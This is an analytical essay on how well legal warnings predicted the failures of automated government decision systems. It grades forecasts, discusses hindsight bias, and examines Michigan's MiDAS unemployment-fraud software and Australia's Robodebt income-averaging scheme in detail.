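# How well legal analysis foresaw the failures of automated decision systems

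## What counts as a legal forecast and how to grade one

Governments and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, who owes a debt and who can borrow. Some of these systems have failed badly. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts that had no lawful basis, Dutch tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and the British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute people who ran its branches. Lawyers and legal scholars often warned about automated decisions before such scandals broke. It is hard to judge how much they foresaw, because a warning can be right about the law but wrong about nearly everything else, and almost any warning seems more accurate after a disaster.

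### The systems, and the view from a desk

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, such as one about a debt, a benefit or a loan. An official often still signs off on the decision, but the system counts as automated if the official nearly always accepts the software's output. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly covers software that gives an officer a score or a summary, even when the officer makes the final decision.

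An automated decision system can be simple. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) describes an Idaho case in which a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut Medicaid (public health cover) by twenty or thirty percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court found the cut unconstitutional.

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that somebody wrote down in advance. The Canadian guide gives the example of software that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over, where the regulation clearly sets that age. A statistical system uses patterns in past data to estimate something, such as the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent. When officials use such scores to choose which people or applications to check, the software is a risk classification model. A mistake in a fixed rule affects everyone in the same position,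 and a lawyer who can get hold of the rule can compare it with the statute. A statistical score can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person, and no clause of the statute corresponds to it.

Canada's directive excludes software that only applies clear legal criteria. Australian officials use a broader definition. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, includes programs that calculate a payment from a statutory formula. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information regulator (OAIC), recommends that agencies disclose everything "from simple calculators to machine learning". The broader definition fits the history of failures better, since a simple rule applied to bad data can do a great deal of damage.

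Desk-based legal analysis, which lawyers call doctrinal research, means reasoning from statutes, cases and published documents, without testing the system or studying the people it affects. Hutchinson and Duncan (2012), in *Defining and Describing What We Do*, split it into two steps, finding the law and then interpreting it. The interpretation depends on the researcher's expertise, views and methods, so two competent lawyers can disagree about the same statute.

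In its basic form, legal deduction means deciding whether a set of facts falls under a rule. A second weakness is that a lawyer working at a desk gets those facts mostly from what the agency or lender has published about itself. But the method is inexpensive and requires no access to the code, and a lawyer can use it before the system exists.

### Three different predictions

A hypothetical agency pays a higher benefit to people who live alone. It introduces software that compares its files with the population register. Whenever two adults appear at one address, the software treats them as a couple, calculates an overpayment and sends a demand. The debt stands unless the recipient proves within 28 days that they live alone.

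A legality forecast is a prediction that a practice breaks the law or that a court will say so. Suppose a statute lets an agency recover an overpayment only if the agency has established that there was one. A lawyer publishes an article arguing that the agency's scheme is unlawful because it reverses the burden of proof, the rule on who must establish a disputed fact (here, whether the debt exists). If a court agrees three years later, the lawyer's forecast was correct.

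The article also contains a failure forecast, a prediction of how the system will go wrong. The lawyer expects trouble from stale register entries, such as those of former flatmates who never changed their address. Instead, the software drops flat numbers when it compares addresses, so it treats everybody in an apartment block as sharing one home. Nobody could have learned this from the statute, but running the software on a few hundred known addresses could have revealed it in an afternoon.

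Another kind of legal forecast is the effects forecast, a prediction of who will be harmed, how badly and in what numbers. The lawyer expects small debts for a few hundred students in shared houses, most of whom would dispute them. Instead, 30,000 pensioners in large blocks receive demands, and 12,000 of them do not reply in time and end up with debts for money they never owed.

The lawyer was right about the law but wrong about the mechanism and the victims. The legality forecast still deserves credit because the lawyer identified the rule that turned errors into debts, even without knowing which error would occur. If the agency had to prove each debt, an official would have to open each file and should catch most of the mistakes. Because the recipient had to disprove the debt instead, every unanswered letter became a debt.

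Technical researchers, like lawyers, can foresee how a system might fail and still miss whom it would hurt. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms. It notes that lists of system failures help people examine how a particular technology might break, but are often of limited help in anticipating who or what is harmed. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined the impact statements in 35 papers from a large AI conference. Some of the researchers overlooked disadvantaged groups altogether, or understood harm only as harm to a company or as some kind of mass disaster.

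A forecast of disparate impact is a legality forecast that depends on an effects forecast. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, without adequate justification. A lawyer can state that test without data, but needs figures on who received the letters to tell whether the address software fails it. If the lawyer is wrong about the effects, the legal conclusion fails too.

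### Five questions for every warning

1. When did the warning appear? It might come before anyone designed the system, after launch, or after public exposure. Timing cuts both ways. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote what Collingridge called the "dilemma of control": while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee the need, and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. An early warning deserves more credit as foresight, and some allowance for vagueness.

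2. How specific was it? The Ombudsman's guide names algorithmic bias, inaccurate decisions and unclear reasons as key risks of automation. That is sensible advice to an agency, but nearly any failure would match one of the three. "This software will treat neighbours as couples" could easily turn out false, so it earns more if it turns out true.

3. Was the predicted mechanism the real one? An author who predicts biased data has not foreseen a scandal that came from a misread statute, even if both ended in wrongful debts.

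4. Did the author foresee the scale and the victims? "Some people may suffer" does not count. A warning that named the right group but expected hundreds of cases where there were hundreds of thousands gets part of the credit.

5. Was there uptake? Uptake is whether the warning reached someone able to act on it, and whether they acted. It is a separate matter from accuracy. An article can be right on every point and sit in a law journal that no official opens, and an official can read a warning, understand it and carry on.

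Combining the answers into one mark would not make sense. The lawyer in the invented case would do well on specificity and badly on victims, and an average would hide both results.

### No probabilities, and a lot of ifs

Weather forecasters are easy to check. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, with rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, also gives a score for each day. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster with the lowest average score over many days is the best.

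Legal warnings rarely include a probability, so they can't be graded by squared error. A typical warning is that if the agency relies on matched records alone, its debts will be unlawful. Researchers have got lawyers to estimate the probabilities of outcomes in court cases, but a scholar writing about a new benefits system usually gives no such estimate. A single number would not help much anyway. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, points out that there is no clear way to assign a probability to a unique event. If somebody puts the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7 percent, nobody can prove them wrong.

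The "if" makes a forecast harder to grade than the missing number does. Suppose the agency in the invented case reads the article and requires an official to check every match. The wrongful debts never appear, so the warning later looks unfounded even though it was correct and useful. A forecast therefore counts as a false alarm only if the system ran, somebody examined it, and the predicted failure did not occur. If the agency changed the system first, the absence of failure does not count against the warning.

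A legal forecast can be graded only if the system was used and someone then examined the results. Richardson writes that most government projects of this kind lack meaningful transparency and retrospective evaluation. Boston's public schools were an exception. They commissioned a study, which found that their software for assigning pupils to schools had intensified segregation. Without that study, anybody who had predicted segregation would have looked mistaken. Proven false alarms are also scarce because so few systems are evaluated, so their scarcity is poor evidence that lawyers seldom raise them.

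### Hindsight, and the trouble with starting from scandals

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event.

Fischhoff's experiments show that being told an outcome makes it seem to have been likelier. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. Some students got only the passage. Others also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of the four groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. In one version, students who got only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while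 those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. The reported outcome seemed likelier in all 24 such comparisons across the events, and on average the report roughly doubled the odds.

In another experiment, he told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what people who had not been told the outcome had known. A reader who knows about a scandal is likely to make the same error about a law professor who wrote ten years before it.

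The students also rated how much each detail in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and students who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. The same thing can happen with legal writing. One paragraph about data matching, among hundreds about other dangers, is unremarkable until a data-matching scandal makes it look prophetic.

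The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, in 2021 with 890 participants, succeeded, and the two from 2024 and 2025 failed. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect in two different designs at once, and the 2012 review puts the literature at more than 800 papers. The bias is very probably real, but its size in any particular reader is unknown.

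According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. For legal warnings, that means relying on the dated text, reading the predictions that failed as well as the one that came true, and asking what the author could have known that year.

A reader who looked for warnings only about systems that ended in scandal would go wrong even without hindsight bias. A hypothetical example has 100 automated systems, 10 of which end in scandal, and two groups of lawyers.

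| | Lawyers who warn about most systems | Lawyers who pick their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals that had a prior warning | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Other systems that had a prior warning | 54 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Share of warnings that came before a scandal | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Someone who studies only the ten scandals sees the top row, where the two groups look equally far-sighted. But the warnings from the lawyers in the left-hand column don't help an agency predict which systems will fail, because the systems they warned about fail at the same 10 percent rate as all the systems. The two groups differ only in their forecasts for the systems that never made the news.

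Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies of comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article, argues that the problem should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their own cases.

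Seawright and Gerring (2008) argue in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that choosing cases at random is likely to cause serious problems when the sample is very small. Seven systems chosen at random could easily all be ones that nobody had written about. There is also no full list of systems to choose from.

The seven cases below deliberately include both well-known scandals and cases that could count against the lawyers, because the legal analysis was mistaken, raised a false alarm, or led a court to stop a system before anyone had shown harm. They cover private lending as well as government, since disputes over automated credit seldom culminate in a single public inquiry. The selection still leans towards systems that somebody sued over, investigated or reported on. It omits systems that failed without a lawsuit or newspaper story, and nobody knows how many there are.

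## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and a warning from 2008

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran software that accused people of benefit fraud, ruled on the accusation and collected the money, often before any official had looked at the case. Most of the rulings that the state later checked were wrong. In 2008, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, had warned in *Technological Due Process* that systems of this kind were taking away people's legal protections against mistaken government decisions. She drew her evidence from failures of similar software in federal agencies and in states other than Michigan.

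### The failures Citron started from

Most of the evidence came from Colorado. In September 2004, after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties, the state launched a system that worked out who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare. Before the launch, about 2.93 percent of food stamp decisions were wrong. In 2005, 7.42 percent were wrong, compared with 5.48 percent nationally. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications they sampled and in 41 percent of the Medicaid cases. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. The state took two years to remove it, even though newspapers had reported the problem.

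Other systems had similar trouble. In a 2007 audit in Texas, the state's software got four of six food stamp test cases wrong. In California, according to a class action, software cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had missed an annual review that no law required. A federal database used to find parents who owe child support identified the wrong man for a $206,000 debt, and he and his lawyer needed over two months to convince prosecutors of the mistake. Between 2003 and January 2006, the federal screening centre received tens of thousands of "No Fly" matches, more than half of which were cases of mistaken identity.

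The article was therefore less of a prophecy than it can seem today, because Citron was generalising from observed failures at least as much as deducing from legal doctrine. Beyond desk-based legal analysis, Citron obtained Colorado's notes on its corrections through a public records request and interviewed officials, legal aid lawyers and a systems analyst. This method is good at showing how such systems fail, but it can't show how often, because Citron collected failures and did not count the systems that worked. Citron also acknowledged that Colorado was a worst case.

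### From failures to a legal argument

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means telling the person what is happening and giving them a chance to object. When an agency makes a general rule, the public can normally comment before it takes effect. Citron argued that software makes general rules and decides individual cases at once, and that the people it affects get neither protection.

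The argument begins with notice, the requirement that an agency tell people enough to contest its decision. Colorado's system gave "Eligibility Denied" as its only explanation, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Some people alleged to owe child support never heard of the claim against them, so states could win by default, garnish their wages and intercept their tax refunds. The bad letters stemmed from a choice to build the Colorado and Texas systems without an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so even officials could not reconstruct the reasons.

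Citron also expected hearings to work badly, because she inferred that the officers who hear appeals would presume the computer was right. (English criminal law formally adopted a similar presumption, with serious consequences in the Post Office Horizon prosecutions.) Research has found that people who operate automated equipment tend to accept the computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction, a habit known as automation bias. Staff in Colorado, Texas and California reviewed the software's results before they became final, and vast numbers of errors still got through. Claimants can have a hearing officer removed for having a personal stake in the case, but not for trusting computers too much. The argument about hearings has weaker support than the one about notice, because the research came from aviation and engineering, not from hearings.

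Citron also argued that programmers were, in effect, making new rules that no one had published or debated. Federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Colorado's software prompted staff to say whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. A person who lost benefits could not tell whether the cause was a wrong fact or a wrong rule.

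The last step concerns the test that courts use to decide how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose a claimant has $2,000 at stake, and an expert who reads the software's code would cut the chance of a wrong decision by 50 percentage points. The expert's work is worth $1,000 to this claimant. If the expert charges $40,000, the court will refuse. But if the same flaw affects 5,000 other claimants in the same way, finding it is worth another $5 million, and the expert needs to find it only once. (The figures are invented.)

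The test works differently for ordinary hearings, where the cost recurs with every case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for nine suspended school students, partly because every student suspended in future would have needed one too. Citron argued that for software, a court should weigh the one-time cost of an expert against the benefit to everyone whose case will be decided using the program. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the agency will fix a flaw once someone has found it. Colorado's two-year delay over the cancer rule shows that fixing a flaw can be harder than finding it.

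Citron recommended that agencies build audit trails, train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain any reliance on the computer. Agencies should also publish the source code, consult the public on the design, and run test cases written by independent policy experts before launch and after every change. They should not automate decisions that call for human judgement. Citron pointed to Australia as a country that had already embraced audit trails, and some years later Australia launched Robodebt.

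### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into a debt

Michigan had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency had also gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. It hired the consulting company CSG Government Solutions and the software company FAST Enterprises to modernise its systems.

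The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* (2020) gives the fullest account of the result. CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that an overpayment was a mistake. Other advice would have protected claimants. CSG wanted the forms to explain the accusation clearly and an examiner to review the software's recommendations. The agency went ahead without those safeguards.

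The software was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, and it used simple decision rules. A fully automatic case went like this:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
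3. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded that the person had knowingly lied or hidden information. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the person wrote that any false information was unintentional.
4. It sent out a demand for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Two of the three documents in the set had the same title and form number but different contents.
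5. The person had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.
6. After that, the system intercepted tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Staff sometimes handled one or more stages of the process themselves, but they applied the same rules, so their decisions could be just as mechanical.

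The agency's own calculations created some discrepancies. If the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible earnings information, the agency's policy was to spread the earnings evenly over a period. For example, an employer might report $6,500 for a 13-week quarter in which the worker earned all of it in the first ten weeks and claimed benefits for the last three. Averaging puts $500 in every week, so the worker appears to have had wages while claiming. Robodebt relied on a similar calculation.

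The agency also applied the system to old claims, whose claimants had little reason to check for its mail. Kristen Mendyk's benefits had ended in March 2012. In November 2013 MiDAS sent a fraud questionnaire to an address she had left, then decided three fraud cases against her at night, in steps seconds apart. She was billed $9,355 for overpayments and $22,702 in penalties, plus interest, and the state took $5,983.71 of it from her tax refunds and pay. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming in June 2013, did not answer a questionnaire on the agency's website. In May 2015 she was charged $7,095 and a 400 percent penalty of $28,380. Mendyk admitted that she had misreported her wages, though she said it was by mistake, and Cahoo admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails.

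### How many people

Published counts of the false accusations range from 20,000 to more than 50,000 because they cover different cases. The firmest figure comes from the state's Auditor General, who reviewed 22,000 MiDAS fraud findings, 93 percent of which did not involve fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reports these results. They amount to about 20,500 false findings, which explains the figure of 20,000. Some of the people falsely accused of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

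The figure of 40,000 is an estimate for 2013 to 2015, including cases outside that review. Carr gives it as the number of people wrongly accused. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) uses it for the workers who could bring claims, while Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) more cautiously says "as many as 40,000". Carr also describes 93 percent as the error rate of the whole system, but the audit supports that rate only for the 22,000 findings reviewed.

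The highest figure comes from a January 2017 Detroit Free Press story, which Carr cites. The newspaper reported in its headline that false cases "may hit 50,000", while the agency was reviewing about 31,000 more. Adding those to the 20,000 already known gives a little over 50,000, so the figure looks like an upper limit that assumes every remaining case was false. Some counts are also of cases and others of people, and Mendyk alone had three cases. The safest estimate is at least 20,000 false findings, and probably many more.

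### Eight years in court

The agency turned off automatic fraud rulings in August 2015, after staff told its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. In November the U.S. Department of Labor concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations. A separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement under which the state suspended collection and reviewed the automated findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

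Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on September 9, 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him "null and void", and it eventually returned his money. The case then spent years on preliminary questions. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed it as filed too late, but the state's highest court revived it in 2019, ruling that the deadline ran from the seizure of the money and not from the fraud notice.

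In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have refused damages under a legal test from 1987, and objected that the majority had replaced that test although the plaintiffs had not asked it to. To settle the legal question, the majority assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not find that MiDAS had violated due process. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees, for about 3,000 of the 40,000 people whom the system may have accused.

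The federal case, *Cahoo*, went less well for the claimants. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their due process claim proceed, but the district court later refused to let them sue as a class, which left four individual plaintiffs. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit as *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of the three judges held that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune. Officials owe damages only if earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. These four plaintiffs had lost money months or years after the notices, with several chances to appeal in between, and the majority found no earlier case close enough. The plaintiffs' lawyer cited *Cosby v. Ward*, a 1988 decision that Citron had also cited against computer-generated notices, but the court thought it too different. The majority agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter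 of policy". The dissenting judge would have sent the case to a jury.

### How the warning compares with the outcome

Citron was most accurate about notice. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer opened, and they did not explain why the agency suspected intent. People who did not reply received default findings, had their wages garnished and lost tax refunds. The article had already traced the same sequence in child support cases. Its legal reasoning also held up. Citron expected agencies to argue that a coding error was an unpredictable accident, like a prison guard losing an inmate's mail, so a remedy afterwards was enough. The article answered that such errors were foreseeable and that people needed protection before they lost anything. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar defence because the alleged harm came from the state's established procedure,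 not a random act. The 2023 ruling narrowed the victory because these plaintiffs could have appealed before they lost money.

Citron's advice against automating matters of judgement was also right, although she did not apply it to benefit fraud. Even the judges who ruled for the supervisors in 2023 wrote that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a claimant's intent.

The prediction about programmers fits Michigan badly. The agency wrote the decision rules, and FAST coded them as instructed. The software would have passed a test against the agency's instructions. Independent experts might have caught the problem by comparing the software with the statute, so Citron's remedy suited this case better than her prediction did.

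The Michigan case barely tested the prediction about hearing officers, because many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. The agency's staff had been reluctant to call people frauds, and the consultants advised management to change that, so automation bias does not explain how the problem began. The *Mathews* test did not decide the litigation, but something like Citron's complaint about it came true when the court refused to certify a class. The judges considered a fault common to thousands of cases as four separate disputes, each with its own awkward facts.

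Citron's article describes nothing like the 400 percent penalties, which turned modest overpayments into bills that drove some people towards bankruptcy. She also did not foresee that a state could gain money from its errors. She expected governments to automate to save on staff, and contractors to skimp on testing to keep their bids low. In Colorado, errors cost the state money, since the federal government sought more than $10 million for overpaid food stamps. In Michigan, false findings of fraud brought money in, and Carr lists raising revenue among the reasons for adopting the system. An agency that gains money from its mistakes has less reason to look for them. Citron's remedies were designed to prevent wrong decisions, and they offered little to people who had already lost money and would wait more than eight years for a settlement.

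There is no sign that anyone at the agency read the article, but officials heard similar warnings directly. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer and former director, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". As a defendant, he had an interest in saying so, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) notes that it is unclear which director he told. In September 2015 the Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey in writing that an automated system could not make these findings. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The agency's later formal response, which Geskey drafted, repeated her position.

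## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government billed people for welfare overpayments that it inferred from tax records. It began in 2015, and the government gave up its central method in November 2019. Unlike Citron, who had never seen Michigan's software when she published her warning, government lawyers studied Robodebt while it was still a proposal and wrote that its way of calculating debts might not fit the legislation.

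Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services devised it and ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The Department of Social Services handled the legislation and policy.

### How averaging created a debt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office as one total for the period of employment, which may be a whole year. Income averaging means dividing that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treating the result as the person's earnings in each one.

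Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. The worker reports this correctly. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work. Suppose also, as a simplified version of the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. On the averaged figure, the benefit should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 lower in each fortnight on benefit. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the true overpayment is zero. Robodebt often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

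Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. In 2014, though, the pay of about 53 percent of casual workers varied from one pay period to the next, according to official figures cited by Austaxpolicy, an academic tax blog.

Centrelink's system could bill people for false debts even when they gave it correct information. *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system* (Butt, 2017) describes a client, called Max, from the casework of a network of welfare rights services. Max lost his job in late 2010, spent about nine months on unemployment benefit and then found full-time work. Years later, Centrelink asked him to confirm that his old employer had paid him about A$18,000 in 2010–11, and he did, because the figure was correct. The software spread the money across the whole year, including the months when he was unemployed, and billed him for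 a debt and a penalty. He had told Centrelink in 2010 when he lost the job, but he had to show the date before an officer cut the debt to zero.

Centrelink had compared its files with tax records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies, checked them, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had 21 days to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not reply, or agreed with the annual income total, the software averaged that total. This in effect reversed the burden of proof. Human Services expected to carry out about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17.

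Many people had no realistic way to respond. The reviews went back about five years, so letters went to old addresses, and Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. In 2015 pilots, about 60 percent of the people the department tried to contact did not answer. Michigan's MiDAS system had also assigned debts to people who did not respond, though it spread earnings over a quarter rather than a year.

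### What officials knew before Cabinet approved it

The earliest relevant warning came in 2004, when the Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government on administrative law, published a report on automated decisions with 27 principles for agencies. *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (Carney 2018) cites it for the requirement that a decision rest on evidence that rationally supports it, and Butt cites it on discretion. The Council thought that agencies should not automate decisions that call for judgement, because the software could constrain the official who is supposed to exercise it. Robodebt's penalty was a decision of this kind. The law allowed it only if a person had, for example, knowingly given false information or had no reasonable excuse for failing to report income, and in many cases the software applied it without any check that such a condition was met.

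The Council's report came eleven years before Robodebt, which breached both of the report's principles. But the principles were so general that an official who believed a yearly wage divided by 26 was good evidence of fortnightly income could have agreed with the whole report. The government stopped funding the Council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the tribunal for benefit appeals, said in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, that a working Council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme.

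The precise warnings came in 2014. That June, officials in the Department of Human Services proposed averaging income and cited a section of the Social Security Act that they believed allowed it. The officials, who were not lawyers, had misread the section, which permits averaging only in a few defined circumstances. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the acting director of a policy branch in the Department of Social Services wrote in November that the method "does not accord with legislation", which requires a fortnightly assessment.

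In December, the department's lawyers gave the same answer more cautiously. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) quotes their view that a debt calculated by smoothing annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A former Social Services director who received the advice told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", the broadcaster SBS reported.

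In 2014 Human Services also compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that officers had calculated by hand, and the two differed in just over 95 percent of cases. The lawyers could tell from the statute that an annual average was the wrong input, but only a test could show how often it led to a wrong answer. So before the scheme reached Cabinet, officials had both a sound forecast of the legal problem and strong evidence that the calculations would go wrong.

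Officials in Human Services responded to the legal objection by rewording the proposal. In January 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager there, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison. He also removed the statement that the plan needed new legislation. Social Services got part of the warning restored. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February said the law would have to change but did not clearly explain why.

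The warning was missing again from the proposal that Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March. The proposal stated that no legislation was necessary and that Centrelink would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had intended to mislead Cabinet, and that Morrison had let it happen by failing to ask why the legal position had changed.

The officials had a reason to avoid asking Parliament to make averaging lawful for old claims. It would have meant retrospectively changing the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met strong opposition. The 2014 advice therefore threatened the whole scheme and the A$1.7 billion the government expected to save over five years from a package in which Robodebt was the main item.

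### The critics and the Ombudsman in 2017

Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, about averaging, the penalty and the difficulty of finding old pay records. The council was reporting harm already happening more than predicting it, but it identified the problem correctly. Tudge improved parts of the process but kept using averaging.

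On 8 March 2017, two people who knew welfare law well reached different conclusions about whether income averaging was legal. One of them, Butt, called it "a complex question" in an article published that day. He pointed out that the legislation allowed averaging only for some pensioners, not for most people in the scheme. But he saw the average as a mistaken assumption about the facts, and Australian courts usually leave such mistakes to tribunals, which can decide a case afresh. A court might still consider whether Parliament had meant to authorise such an error-prone method, though Butt doubted that a suitable case would be brought.

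The other was Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions. He ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment, so there was no debt in law. They disagreed about whether averaged income is weak evidence of what somebody earned in a given fortnight or no evidence at all. A tribunal can correct a decision based on weak evidence, but a decision with no evidence to support it is legally invalid. The government eventually accepted Carney's answer.

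Butt better predicted what happened next. He expected Centrelink and the tribunal to fix individual debts when people complained, and he saw that this could keep the courts from ruling on whether the whole scheme was legal. In the case Carney heard, according to Kyrou, the department left two of his legal questions unanswered and did not attend the hearing. The department found no grounds for an appeal and continued averaging. Carney ruled against averaging in four more cases that year, but those rulings did not change the scheme either.

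The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so people who received a demand could not learn that others had won. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging. In May 2018, officials recommended against appealing one of them because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

Kyrou also counts about 114 decisions, roughly one in five of the total, in which tribunal members accepted averaging. This suggests that the law seemed less obvious then than it does now, though some of these cases may have involved people with steady wages, for whom an average is reasonable evidence.

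The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, gave the opinion that helped the government most. In April 2017 the acting Ombudsman reported many technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. He wrote that its rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Yet his report included five people whose combined debts fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210 after correction. He chose these cases as examples, so they do not show the average error, but they seem inconsistent with his conclusion.

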